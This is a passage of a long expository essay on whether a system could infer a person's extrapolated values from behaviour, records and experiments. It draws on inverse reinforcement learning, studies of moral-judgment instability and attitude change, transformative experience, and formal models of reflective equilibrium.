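The simplicity argument depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code. The further claim that sensible explanations are longer than the absurd ones is a conjecture based on how much detail it takes to describe human biases. The theorem also covers only behaviour. Two brains can produce the same behaviour through different processes, so the complete brain readout that Yudkowsky imagined would contain more information than π, but somebody would still have to decide which brain activity counted as a want and which as an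 error.

### Adding assumptions about people

The usual reply is that people guess each other's aims all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and infer that people must share assumptions they did not get from observation. They call these *normative assumptions* because they concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. For example, a modeller could assume that people usually avoid pain, or that someone who screams at a falling rock wants it to miss.

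The inference can work if the method makes strong enough assumptions. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) reports a computer simulation of two people who shared a goal but held different beliefs about how a robot could reach it. They made different choices, but the method recovered the same goal from both because it assumed a rule for how their beliefs affected their choices.

Even if we assume that people plan well, their choices leave some ambiguity about what they value. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that certain changes to a reward function leave every choice the same, so no amount of data on choices can reveal them. For example, suppose we charge Fred to enter each room and refund him once he is inside, with interest to offset his impatience. He will go where he would have gone without the charge.

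These ambiguities matter more for extrapolation than for ordinary prediction. Two models can fit everything Fred has done but give different predictions of what he would do after losing his hatred. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* warns that a model can match behaviour perfectly and still get counterfactuals wrong, although it also cites work showing that some counterfactual predictions hold even when the data don't fully determine the reward.

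A modeller could borrow assumptions from psychology and list the known biases, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the list may miss important ones. People also agree least in the cases where the model most needs an assumption. Almost everyone will grant that Fred wants the diamond, but people will differ on whether his anger at Steve distorts his judgment or expresses what he cares about. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

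### What a system could learn from records alone

Suppose a system has all of Fred's letters, diaries and purchase records but can't speak to him. It could still learn a lot about him, such as what he knew on a given date, which promises he kept and how he behaved when his brother was in danger, a situation no questionnaire could reproduce.

But if his letters never mention hating Steve, he may not hate him, may not have noticed that he does, or may be hiding it from the people he writes to. More letters to the same people won't necessarily help. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves something similar for records of people's choices between two options. If Fred buys the same loaf every week, he may like it best, he may not look at any others, or he may take whatever is at the front of the shelf. For any ranking of the loaves you propose, some combination of attention and default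 habits explains the purchases equally well. More passive data, or a larger model trained on it, doesn't fix this.

Sometimes a chance event provides the same evidence as an experiment. The shop may have rearranged its shelves, or Fred may have learned that Steve was innocent of an attack and written to a friend that night. If the letter shows that Fred was as angry at Steve as before, that is evidence that the attack was never the main reason. A system limited to records can only use the chance events they contain, and there may be none that reveal Fred's deepest wishes. A language model answering survey questions on his behalf would have to guess at those wishes.

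Records also rarely contain the same question asked twice, or asked with a different question before it, so they give little idea of how stable a person's answer is.

### Order effects in philosophers' judgments

Psychologists showed that irrelevant details can shift ordinary people's moral verdicts. Some philosophers replied that trained experts would do better, which Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls the expertise defence. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested this defence by giving hypothetical cases in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. The order affected all three groups by similar amounts.

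In a follow-up, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they tried to eliminate the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone read the Switch case, in which a runaway boxcar would kill five people, but somebody diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it kills one. Each participant also read either the Push case, in which somebody shoves a hiker into the boxcar's path, or the Drop case, in which a lever drops a person through a trapdoor. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

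Participants gave Switch an average rating of 3.2 when they saw it first and 4.2 when they saw it second. When Switch came first, 24 per cent rated Push and Switch the same, compared with 45 per cent when Push came first. For Drop and Switch, the figures were 46 and 70 per cent. Because the order was random, these gaps suggest that at least a fifth of participants would have answered differently if they had seen the two cases in the opposite order.

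The philosophers showed no clear advantage. Among the professors specialising in ethics, the share giving equal ratings went from 26 to 56 per cent, although this larger gap could be due to chance. The researchers told half of all participants to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others, but the order affected them just as much. Their median time on the first case was 98 seconds, far less than Yudkowsky's extra year.

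Wording mattered even more. Some participants had to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 800 people. One would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. In scenarios of this kind, 32 per cent of the philosophers chose the gamble when they read the outcomes as lives saved, and 79 per cent did when they read them as deaths.

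General principles may be steadier. In the 2012 study, the order in which philosophers saw the cases shifted their support for the doctrine of double effect by 16 percentage points. The doctrine holds that killing as a means is worse than killing as a side effect. In the follow-up, the shift was 3 points, well within what chance could produce.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman allow that some of these effects may be rational. Someone who has just condemned pushing the hiker may feel they should judge Switch consistently, which is close to what reflective equilibrium requires. A starting state can record both answers without deciding whether the effect is rational. For a typical participant, it would record that Switch seems mildly good when it comes first and roughly neutral when it comes after Push.

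### Asking the same person again

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked 30 people in one study and 82 in another which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Participants took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, with the layout changed to make the repetition less noticeable. In the larger study, participants gave their usual answer at least 99 per cent of the time when nearly everybody agreed about the pair, but 86 to 88 per cent of the time when the pair divided people. Across both studies, they gave their usual answer to the divisive pairs 82 to 90 per cent of the time.

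Accidental choices are an unlikely explanation, because the larger study asked people to confirm each choice and they went back less than 2 per cent of the time. The kidney questions are not unusual either, since Boerstler and colleagues cite earlier work in which 8 to 20 per cent of participants switched sides on dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others.

A person who gives their usual answer 86 per cent of the time will, if asked twice, give different answers about 24 per cent of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). So if Fred gives different answers in June and July, he may not have changed his mind.

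In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version and analysed answers from 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, 6 to 20 per cent of answers differed from the person's usual one, and answers varied more on harder pairs. This measure doesn't account for the order of answers. Someone who chose patient A three times and then patient B three times gets the same score as someone who alternated, though only the first pattern looks like a change of mind.

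The researchers therefore also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session. The models agreed less as the sessions got further apart, which purely independent noise would not produce. Some participants seemed to rely on fewer features of the kidney patients over time. They may have worked out what mattered to them or become bored with the task, and we can't tell which from their choices alone.

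### Correcting for measurement error

Surveys that follow people's values over many years face the same problem. Suppose researchers measure how strongly 1,000 people favour mercy, then measure it again two years later, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.7. It looks as though many people have moved relative to one another. But suppose the scale has a reliability of 0.7 on both occasions, meaning that 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people and the rest is error. Error lowers the correlation, and the standard correction divides by the square root of the two reliabilities multiplied together:

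estimated true correlation = 0.7 / √(0.7 × 0.7) = 1.0.

On this estimate, nobody's position relative to the others has changed, and all of the apparent movement could be noise. Everyone might still have become more merciful by the same amount, because a shift that everyone shares does not affect a correlation.

The answer is sensitive to the reliability figure. If the reliability were 0.8, the corrected correlation would be about 0.88, which leaves room for real change. With a reliability of 0.6, it would be 1.17, which is impossible, so the estimate or an assumption would have to be wrong. The correction assumes that the errors on the two occasions are unrelated. That assumption fails when people remember and repeat a careless answer, which makes them look more stable than they are. If the researchers estimated reliability by asking everyone twice, a week apart, they counted any real change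 of mind during that week as error.

Predicting one person is even harder. Suppose Fred's mercy score rises from 4 to 6 on a nine-point scale with a standard deviation of 2. If the scale's reliability is 0.7, the error has a standard deviation of about 1.1 points for each score and about 1.5 for the difference between them. His score would have to change by about 3 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Asking him four times on each occasion and averaging his answers would halve the error, making a 2-point rise significant, provided that he wasn't just repeating answers he remembered.

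## How information and experience change values

Fred's answers may change between June and July even if nothing happens to him. To measure the effect of a fact or an experience, researchers need a comparison group that didn't receive it, since random variation affects both groups' answers alike. They have run many such experiments with facts, and a few with whole experiences.

A new fact can remove a wish at once. Loeb imagines wanting to see a man hanged, then learning that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused.

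### When a fact removes one reason out of several

That wish depended on a single belief, but most wishes have more than one support. If someone values a plan for what it will achieve, then

value of the plan = Σ (probability of achieving a goal × value of that goal) − cost.

Suppose Fred thinks that killing Steve has a 50 per cent chance of preventing another attack, and he values preventing it at 10. He is sure that killing Steve would also give him revenge, which he values at 4, and he puts the danger and guilt at 6. The plan is worth 5 + 4 − 6 = 3 to him, so he favours it. He then learns that Steve is too ill to hurt anyone again. The plan is now worth −2, so he drops it. If he had valued revenge at 7, the plan would still be worth 1 after the news. In both cases, Fred could have sincerely said beforehand that Steve had to be stopped.

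Political scientists have tested a similar prediction about immigration. John Sides reported at Good Authority that Americans in one study put the foreign-born share of the population at 28 per cent when it was really 12. People with more accurate estimates tend to view immigration more favourably, but this correlation alone doesn't show that correcting other people's estimates would make their views more favourable.

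Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2016), in *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration*, tried this in four national surveys between 2006 and 2010. The surveys randomly assigned respondents to guess the figure, guess it and then read the Census Bureau's estimate, read the estimate without guessing, or do neither, with the options varying by survey. Respondents then said whether the country should admit more or fewer immigrants, on a scale from 1 (increase a lot) to 5 (decrease a lot).

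In 2006, people who read the correction wanted more restriction than people who only guessed (an average of 3.74 against 3.51), but in 2008 those who read the figure wanted less (3.53 against 3.83). Among the 1,863 respondents to the two 2010 surveys, reading the figure moved people 0.10 points towards restriction, with a standard error of 0.07, so the true effect could easily be zero. People whose guesses were furthest off responded no differently from the rest.

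The published version, by Hopkins and colleagues, extends this to seven experiments over 11 years. The researchers' summary, reposted in Hot Air's *Americans vastly overestimate the number of immigrants* (2018), confirms that people absorbed the information. In one experiment, estimates fell by 6 points among people who saw the figure and by 11 among people whose guess the researchers explicitly corrected. The information did not consistently change people's attitudes.

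Hopkins and colleagues suggest that the high estimates may result from disliking immigration rather than cause it. A model trained on ordinary survey data would learn the correlation between estimates and attitudes and wrongly predict that correcting the estimates would change the attitudes.

### Attention as well as belief

A true fact can also push people in the opposite direction from what its content suggests. In March 2017, during the French presidential campaign, Barrera, Guriev and colleagues (*Facts, alternative facts, and fact checking in times of post-truth politics*, 2020) randomly divided 2,480 people from five regions where the far right was strong into four groups. The first group read misleading statements about immigration by the far-right candidate, Marine Le Pen. The second read official figures on the same issues, the third read her statements followed by the figures, and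 the fourth, the control group, read nothing.

Most people who saw the official figures learned them, and they trusted the official sources far more than they trusted Le Pen. But her statements raised the share of people intending to vote for her by 5 percentage points, whether or not the figures followed. The figures alone did not lower her support, and they raised it by 5 points among people who had initially overestimated unemployment among migrants.

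Barrera and colleagues think the most likely explanation involves *salience*, meaning how much an issue is on someone's mind. For example, a voter might give immigration a weight of 0.3 and everything else 0.7. She rates Le Pen +4 on immigration and −2 on the rest, for a total of −0.2. The official figures lower her immigration rating to +3, but reading about migrants for several minutes raises the weight she gives the issue to 0.45. Her total is now 0.25, so she favours Le Pen more than before, even though she has learned that Le Pen was wrong.

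These were intentions that people reported just after reading, and Barrera and colleagues expect such effects to shrink with time. Someone who knew everything would not have just read a page about migrants, so the boost in salience is an effect of the experiment and should probably be left out of the extrapolation. The model has to either estimate what the change in belief would do if attention stayed where it was or specify how a fully informed person divides their attention, because the phrase "knew more" doesn't settle how to treat attention.

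Some information does change attitudes. Grigorieff, Roth and Ubfal (2020), in *Does information change attitudes towards immigrants?*, gave half of their American participants five statistics about immigrants' numbers, unemployment and imprisonment. PsyPost's *Researchers uncover a simple way to positively affect attitudes towards immigration* reports that they became more supportive of legal immigrants and less likely to say that immigrants had brought the country more disadvantages than advantages. In a second experiment, the effect remained a month later. Kustov and Landgrave (2023), in *Informing Voters About Immigration Policy Fosters Pro-immigration Views*, raised support for more open policies by explaining how hard it is to immigrate legally. They argue that earlier corrections may have failed because the facts had little to do with people's reasons for their views.

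That can't be the whole explanation, since welfare use looks like a relevant fact, and Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2026), in *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, again found that correcting Americans' beliefs about it changed their attitudes little. They point to motivated reasoning and "shifting goalposts", in which a person who loses one argument moves on to another. Fred might hear that Steve is too ill to hurt anyone and reply that he deserves to die anyway. He may have invented this reason to protect his plan, or it may have been his main reason all along. Under the formula above, a single correction gives the same result in both cases. Correcting the second reason too, and seeing whether a third appears, would give a better idea of which is true.

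### The same content in a vivid form

Railton wanted the idealised person to be both fully and vividly informed, which assumes that vividness has its own effect. The French experiment hints that it does. Le Pen argued that refugees come for money and not for safety, and her statements raised agreement with this claim by 13 points, or by 7 when the official figures followed. The figures alone had no significant effect on agreement. However, her text was a story with a conclusion, so the experiment doesn't isolate vividness.

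In a well-known study, *Sympathy and Callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) let people donate part of a $5 payment. People gave an average of $2.38 after reading about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and $1.14 after reading statistics about hunger affecting millions. But when Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated the experiment with about 1,000 people in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, they found no such difference. A modeller who had built the original figures into the update rule would have had to remove them. It still seems likely that vivid accounts sometimes move people more than dry ones, but these studies don't establish how large the effect generally is.

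### Experiences that description may not convey

Some things may be impossible to convey through description, however vivid. In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches you something you could not have learned without it and also changes what you care about most. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives her example of durian, a strong-smelling fruit. You don't know what durian is like or how you will value it until you taste it, but tasting it probably won't change your priorities in life, whereas having a child may. Paul concludes that nobody can rationally choose parenthood by comparing how much they would value life with and without it, because they don't know what it will be like and the experience will change the values they would use to judge it.

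Critics of L. A. Paul think people can know more about a transformative experience in advance than she allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reports Elizabeth Harman's suggestion that looking after a much younger sibling tells you something about being a parent. Paul replies that someone who learned enough that way has already been through the transformation. Amy Kind thinks a person with a good imagination could start from babysitting and gradually work up to imagining parenthood. Both suggestions are least plausible for someone blind from birth who wonders what it is like to see.

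People can also use others' reports to estimate how an experience will affect them. If half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous, a pregnant woman might put her own chance of finding it so at 50 per cent. But Sarah Moss points out that the figure might be only 10 per cent among women who decline an epidural, and a woman who doesn't know which group she belongs to can't tell what her own chance is.

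Moss's problem also applies to a system predicting Fred, though Paul's applies much less. To forecast that Fred would come to care more about a daughter than about his feud, the system needs records of men who were like him before they had children, not knowledge of what fatherhood feels like. But it can't easily determine which likenesses matter. The men in the records chose fatherhood, or at least didn't avoid it, while Fred may have avoided it for a reason.

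Even for ordinary events, people who rely on imagination make systematic mistakes about how they will feel. Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert (2003), in *Location, Location, Location*, studied students whose university assigned them to halls of residence by lottery. Beforehand, the students expected a desirable hall to make them much happier than an undesirable one. A year later, the two groups were about equally happy. The students had focused on the buildings and locations, which differed a lot, and had given little weight to social life, which was much the same everywhere. Psychologists call this exaggeration the *impact bias*. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argue that part of it arises because people forecast how they will feel about an event, but researchers later ask them how they feel in general.

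A stranger's report of an experience can predict how much someone will enjoy it better than their own imagination can. In *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (2009), Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues asked women to predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Women who saw only how much another woman had enjoyed meeting the same man predicted more accurately than women who saw his photograph and profile, although most of them expected the profile to be more useful. So a system shouldn't simply ask Fred how he would feel about life as a father or a monk and treat his answer as data about those lives. Reports from fathers and monks are probably better evidence, but the study doesn't show that they would be good enough, because those lives may change a person in ways that a speed date doesn't.

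### Can one judge compare many lives?

Even if the system could correctly forecast all of Fred's possible lives, someone would still have to compare them. David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), argues that no single idealised self could do this, because some lives can be judged only by a person who has lived them, and living one life can leave you unable to experience another without bias. Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, illustrates the bias with someone who lives many versions of his life in turn and remembers them all. News of President Kennedy's assassination shocks him the first time. By the tenth time he lives through 1963, he expects it, so he no longer learns what that life is like for someone living it without those memories.

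Rosati doubts that such a judge makes sense. Norlin (1995), reviewing her argument, describes a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. To appreciate each fully, you have to be a certain sort of person, and anyone who could be both sorts would be so changeable that they would have no personality left to prefer one life to the other. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such a person is hard to imagine. He adds that her argument applies to someone who knows everything, but not to someone who knows as much as they are capable of knowing. According to Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, Loeb has the more practical worries that learning enough would take lifetimes and that the verdict could keep changing as more information came in.

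Sobel considers avoiding the bias by giving the judge amnesia. The judge lives one life, forgets it, lives the next with a fresh mind, and gets all the memories back at the end. Sobel objects that suddenly remembering a life as a monk, along with a thousand others, may be nothing like having been a monk who knew of no other life. The process might also drive the judge mad.

Campbell defends a version of the amnesia proposal in which the judge has less to do. The judge compares lives two at a time and says only which felt more satisfying from the inside. A life earns two points for each win and one for each tie. Suppose X is too close to Y to call, Y is too close to Z, but X is clearly better than Z. X then scores 3, Y scores 2 and Z scores 1, which gives a ranking even though the ties aren't transitive. But Campbell notes that the most satisfying life open to someone might be that of a serial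 killer, and that most people would hope not to want that life even if they knew this. His ranking therefore measures only satisfaction, while extrapolated volition also has to include what a person cares about besides their own satisfaction.

The LessWrong post *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* avoids amnesia by replacing the single judge with a moral parliament of Freds who developed along different paths. It admits that none of them would have the experience to judge every life, and that if most possible lives drove Fred insane, a randomly selected parliament would consist mostly of insane Freds.

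Yudkowsky replied in a comment on the post that the extrapolated volition need not live any of the lives. It can work from an abstract model that describes all of them at once, so there are no experiences to forget and no order of lives to bias the result. He also denied that the right verdict on a life is the one you would give after living it. A version of him addicted to heroin would think heroin was an excellent idea, and he doesn't want that to count as a reason to give him any. He suggested that the system should use his current values to judge the possible lives, including how much he now cares about satisfying desires he doesn't yet have.

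This deals with memory and order. It also helps that a model only has to estimate what Fred would want, so it can survive some errors that would sink a definition of his good. What remains is the choice of values to apply to the lives once the model has described them. Suppose Fred could become a monk or a father, and that the system correctly predicts how each version of him would rate both lives out of ten:

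| Who rates the lives | Life as a monk | Life as a father |
|---|---|---|
| Fred now | 6 | 4 |
| Fred after years as a monk | 8 | 3 |
| Fred after years as a father | 2 | 9 |

Fred's current values favour the monastery. If only the two experienced Freds count, the father and the monk, fatherhood averages 6 and the monastery 5. If all three Freds count equally, the options tie at 5.3. Richard Pettigrew has proposed treating such a choice like one that affects several people, and aiming for the most value across present and future selves. But somebody still has to set the weights, and nobody knows whether the father's 9 and the monk's 8 are on the same scale.

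Relying on Fred's current values excludes the heroin addict's rating of 10, but it also gives no independent weight to the father's 9, even though the father may have learned something about children that Fred doesn't know now. To count the father's rating and exclude the addict's, the system needs the test for endorsed change, which brings back the problem of who has to approve. It could help if Fred already cares about satisfying desires he will only have later, but he may never have considered which of those desires he would want to satisfy. Yudkowsky called the question of judging lives one hasn't led much thornier than the amnesia problem, and said he had no good idea how something without experiences could have values about them.

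Yudkowsky was more confident about another of Sobel's worries, that a self who had known perfection might decide that the ordinary Fred would be better off dead. People typically feel a loss about twice as strongly as an equal gain, so the idealised self might see Fred's life as one enormous loss. Yudkowsky would remove this effect by having the system evaluate outcomes instead of gains and losses. That is reasonable, but it treats part of how Fred values things as a mistake, and as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, the system can't identify such mistakes from his behaviour.

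### When other people assign the experience

Researchers can't randomly assign parenthood. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, life-changing experiences are hard to produce in a laboratory, though psychedelic drugs are a notable exception. But laws and sports leagues sometimes group people with others they would not have chosen, and two studies of such groups tracked people's conduct as well as their opinions.

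In *Familiarity Does Not Breed Contempt* (2019), Gautam Rao studied the effects of a 2007 policy that made many private schools in Delhi give free places to poor children. Wealthy pupils in the new year groups had poor classmates, while slightly older pupils at the same schools did not. Those with poor classmates volunteered more for charity and gave away more in games with real money, even when the other player was also wealthy. Rao also had pupils choose relay race partners, knowing they would spend time playing with their partners afterwards. Pupils with poor classmates were less likely to pass over a fast poor runner for a slower wealthy one. Their English scores fell somewhat, but Rao found no clear effect on their Hindi or mathematics. Personal contact within the class seems to have driven the effects, though Rao compared year groups rather than randomly assigned pupils, so the groups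 could have differed in other ways.

In *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq* (2020), Salma Mousa organised leagues for Christian amateur footballers whom the Islamic State had driven from their homes. She randomly assigned each team either three extra Muslim players or three extra Christians. Christians with Muslim teammates were more likely to vote for a Muslim on another team to receive a sportsmanship prize, to sign up for a mixed team the next season, and to be training with Muslims six months later. They were not much more likely to visit a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul or to attend a mixed social event, and their attitudes towards Muslims in general did not change consistently.

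Suppose Fred joined a team with Steve's cousins. Going by Mousa's results, the safest forecast is that he would pass them the ball and perhaps train with them next year. Predicting that he would forgive their family would be much riskier. Mousa's footballers had volunteered to play in a league, whereas Fred might refuse. A season of football also falls far short of the years of growing up together that Yudkowsky had in mind. Rao's pupils were children who met every school day, and the changes in them extended to people outside the group they had met.

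An update rule fitted to these results can't treat an input as a piece of content alone. "Steve's relatives grieve for their dead" might reach Fred as a sentence, as a film about a funeral, or as a winter spent working beside Steve's widowed aunt. Each needs its own response function within P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, xₜ):

- For the sentence, the rule has to track which wishes depend on the belief, how far Fred trusts the source, and how much the sentence shifts his attention.
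- For the film, it needs Fred's emotional response and the rate at which that response fades, even if his beliefs stay the same.
- For the winter with the aunt, it has to allow for concerns that were not in the starting state at all, such as whether she has enough firewood, and for changes in conduct that don't spread to other settings.

The model needs another function for moral arguments, because they can change a person's mind without adding a fact or an experience. It must also predict beliefs, attitudes and conduct separately. In the American surveys, beliefs changed but attitudes mostly did not, and in Iraq, conduct on the pitch changed without a consistent change in attitudes. A model that stored one number for "attitude to outsiders" would have got both results wrong.

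## Formal models of moral reasoning

Suppose Fred's aunt points out that he thinks hatred never justifies killing, yet admires his great-grandfather for hunting down a murderer he hated. Fred already knew both of these things about himself, but her argument may still make him give up either the belief or the admiration.

### A precise version of reflective equilibrium

*Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) describes reflective equilibrium exactly enough for a computer to carry it out. The model starts with a fixed list of statements about a topic, the negation of each, and a record of which statements follow from which. A person's *commitments*, C, are the statements they accept. C can leave some questions open, and its statements can have conflicting implications, but it never contains both a statement and its negation. The *theory*, T, is a consistent set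 of statements from the same list that serve as principles. C₀ is the person's initial set of commitments.

Each combination of commitments and theory gets a score:

Z = α_A × account(C, T) + α_S × systematicity(T) + α_F × faithfulness(C, C₀).

The three weights add up to one. Account is high when T implies what the person accepts and nothing else. Systematicity is high when a few principles have many implications. Faithfulness falls when the person denies or abandons an initial commitment, but not when they add new ones.

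The simulated person then alternates between two adjustments. They keep their commitments and choose the theory that gives the highest score, then keep that theory and choose the commitments that give the highest score. They stop when neither adjustment changes anything. Beisbart and colleagues prove that the process always stops, because there are only finitely many combinations of theory and commitments and every change raises the score.

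### A simplified example

Suppose Fred starts with three commitments:

- a: It would be wrong to kill Steve out of hatred.
- b: The neighbours did wrong when they beat a thief to death in a rage.
- c: Fred's great-grandfather was right to kill the man who murdered his sister.

He considers two theories. According to T1, killing out of hatred is always wrong, which implies a, b and not-c. According to T2, it is wrong unless it avenges a murder. Steve has hurt people but murdered nobody, so T2 implies all three commitments. We can give T1 a systematicity of 1 and T2 a systematicity of 0.5, because T2 has an exception.

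This example simplifies the published model. Here, account is the share of the three statements on which Fred's commitments agree with his theory, and faithfulness is the share of his three initial commitments that he still holds. The last two columns show the total score for two sets of weights, listed in the order account, systematicity, faithfulness.

| Fred's position | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | Weights 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
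|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts T1, still accepts c | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Adopts T1, rejects c | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Adopts T2, still accepts c | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

With the first set of weights, Fred initially prefers T1 to T2 by 0.87 to 0.85. Once he has adopted T1, rejecting c raises his score to 0.90, so he stops admiring his great-grandfather's deed. With the second set, he prefers T2 by 0.90 to 0.87 and keeps all three commitments. The two Freds start with the same beliefs and judgments but end up disagreeing because one cares more about simple principles and the other about staying close to his initial commitments. A modeller would therefore have to estimate these weights by studying people.

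The alternating steps can also miss the best available position. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, Fred first chooses T2, which scores 0.85, over T1, which scores 0.83. No single adjustment then improves his score, although adopting T1 and rejecting c together would raise it to 0.93. Beisbart and colleagues ask whether a view is justified by the process that led to it or by the quality of the final state. A modeller of extrapolated volition has to decide whether "thought faster" means taking Fred's usual steps more quickly or finding the position that those steps would miss.

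The outcome also depends on how the model measures a mismatch. Beisbart and colleagues subtract the square of the mismatch from one, so a single disagreement among three statements lowers account by 0.11, where the simplified example lowers it by 0.33. If we square the mismatches in both account and faithfulness and change nothing else in the example, the Fred with the second set of weights chooses T1 by 0.96 to 0.90. Rejecting c would raise his score for account exactly as much as it would lower his score for faithfulness, and the rule for ties is to change nothing, so he keeps c. He ends up believing both that killing out of hatred is always wrong and that his great-grandfather was right to do it.

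### Where simulated people end up

Beisbart and colleagues tested their model on a topic with seven statements. Two of these could serve as rival principles, and each settled four of the other five. They set the weights at 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.1 for faithfulness. In one run, the simulated person started with one of the principles and three other statements, one of which contradicted it. The simulated person then gave up that principle and adopted its rival, which implied all three statements.

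In another run, the person started with five statements that favoured neither principle. Two endpoints were equally good, so the choice between them was random. Reversing one of the five statements left only one best endpoint. This sensitivity is a problem for using the model on real people, because one unusual answer, of the kind people gave in the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, could determine which endpoint the model reaches.

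The simulations usually reached the highest-scoring state. With 500 random sets of starting commitments, 95 per cent of runs reached it, and in three quarters of those runs the person accepted exactly what their theory implied. With 500 random sets of weights, the figures were 88 and 65 per cent.

In *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (2023), Freivogel used the model to test whether people who start with different commitments would end up agreeing. He generated 13,000 artificial topics with seven statements each, and ran the model from two random starting points on each topic. About half of the 26,000 starting points led to at least one *full equilibrium*, in which the score is the highest possible and the commitments match the theory's implications exactly. Of these, 77 per cent led to only one. The rest could end in different equilibria because of ties, so even complete knowledge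 of these simulated people would leave some uncertainty about where they end up.

On 2,444 topics, each starting point led to a single full equilibrium, but the two equilibria were the same on only 27 per cent of those topics. People could also move closer without agreeing on everything. The share of pairs whose combined commitments were consistent rose from 7 per cent at the start to 31 per cent by the end.

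Freivogel tested all 2,186 possible starting points on each of 30 topics. On a typical topic, about 870 starting points led to a full equilibrium, and these reached only 22 different equilibria between them. He takes this as evidence against the charge that reflective equilibrium can justify anything. The result is less reassuring for anyone hoping to find one volition for a whole population, because on every topic, each statement was accepted in at least one endpoint and rejected in another.

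His simulated people never talk to each other, and he suggests that real people who discovered such disagreements would reconsider. But talking may not be enough. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a different model, in which every member of a community is certain to reach an equilibrium, and still found it surprisingly hard to get the community to settle on a small number of equilibria. The details of the individual process are also open to revision. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, compared the original model with three variants and concluded that the best choice depends on the context.

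### What the fixed list leaves out

The person in this model has every argument available from the start. Freivogel notes that the path can affect the result only through ties. So the model can't represent a case where Fred's verdict on Steve depends on whose story he hears first. To include that, a modeller would have to add statements to the list as Fred encounters them and let his earlier conclusions affect how he evaluates later ones.

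Doing so would remove the guarantee that he ever stops. In a comment on the 2013 forum post *A couple of quick points about “reflective equilibrium”*, a reader pointed out that a person might have several equilibria, depending on the order in which they consider arguments, or none, if they keep moving between groups of conclusions as they revisit arguments. The proof that the simulated person stops depends on the list and the weights staying the same, and fifty years of growing up would probably change both.

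The model also treats all commitments as equally firm, though Beisbart and colleagues say it would be easy to give each its own strength. The search is harder to fix. At each step, the simulated person considers every possible theory or every possible set of commitments. Seven statements allow 2,187 positions, since the person can accept, reject or stay silent on each one. Freivogel mentions a philosopher's detailed reconstruction of a single principle, about taking precautions against uncertain harms, that involved more than a hundred elements. A hundred statements allow 3¹⁰⁰ positions, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, far more than anyone could check. Having the person change one commitment at a time would be more realistic, but the person could get stuck more often, as Fred did with T2.

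### Learning values from other people

Fred learned much of what he thinks about strangers by watching his family. In his *Précis for “Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence”* (2019), Kleiman-Weiner notes that a child can't see a moral principle, and proposes that people learn such principles by working out the beliefs, desires and intentions behind what others do.

In *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017) turned this idea into a model of how people learn to weigh one person's interests against another's. In the model, an action's value depends on how it affects each person and how much the decision-maker cares about them. The calculation is recursive, so if Fred cares about his aunt, he also cares to some degree about the people she cares about.

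The learner infers these values from what people do. Suppose Fred's aunt has one dose of medicine and must choose between a sick cousin and an equally sick stranger. Fred thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that she puts family first, in which case she would help the stranger one time in ten, and a 20 per cent chance that she is impartial, in which case she would help either equally often. She gives the dose to the stranger. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she is impartial rises from 20 to 56 per cent, and a second such choice raises it to 86 per cent. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use a *hierarchical* version of this inference, in which people's choices are evidence about their own values, and their values are evidence about those of their group. A child can therefore learn a lot from a few choices and apply it to people they have never met.

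This inference avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem only because it assumes that people usually act on their values.

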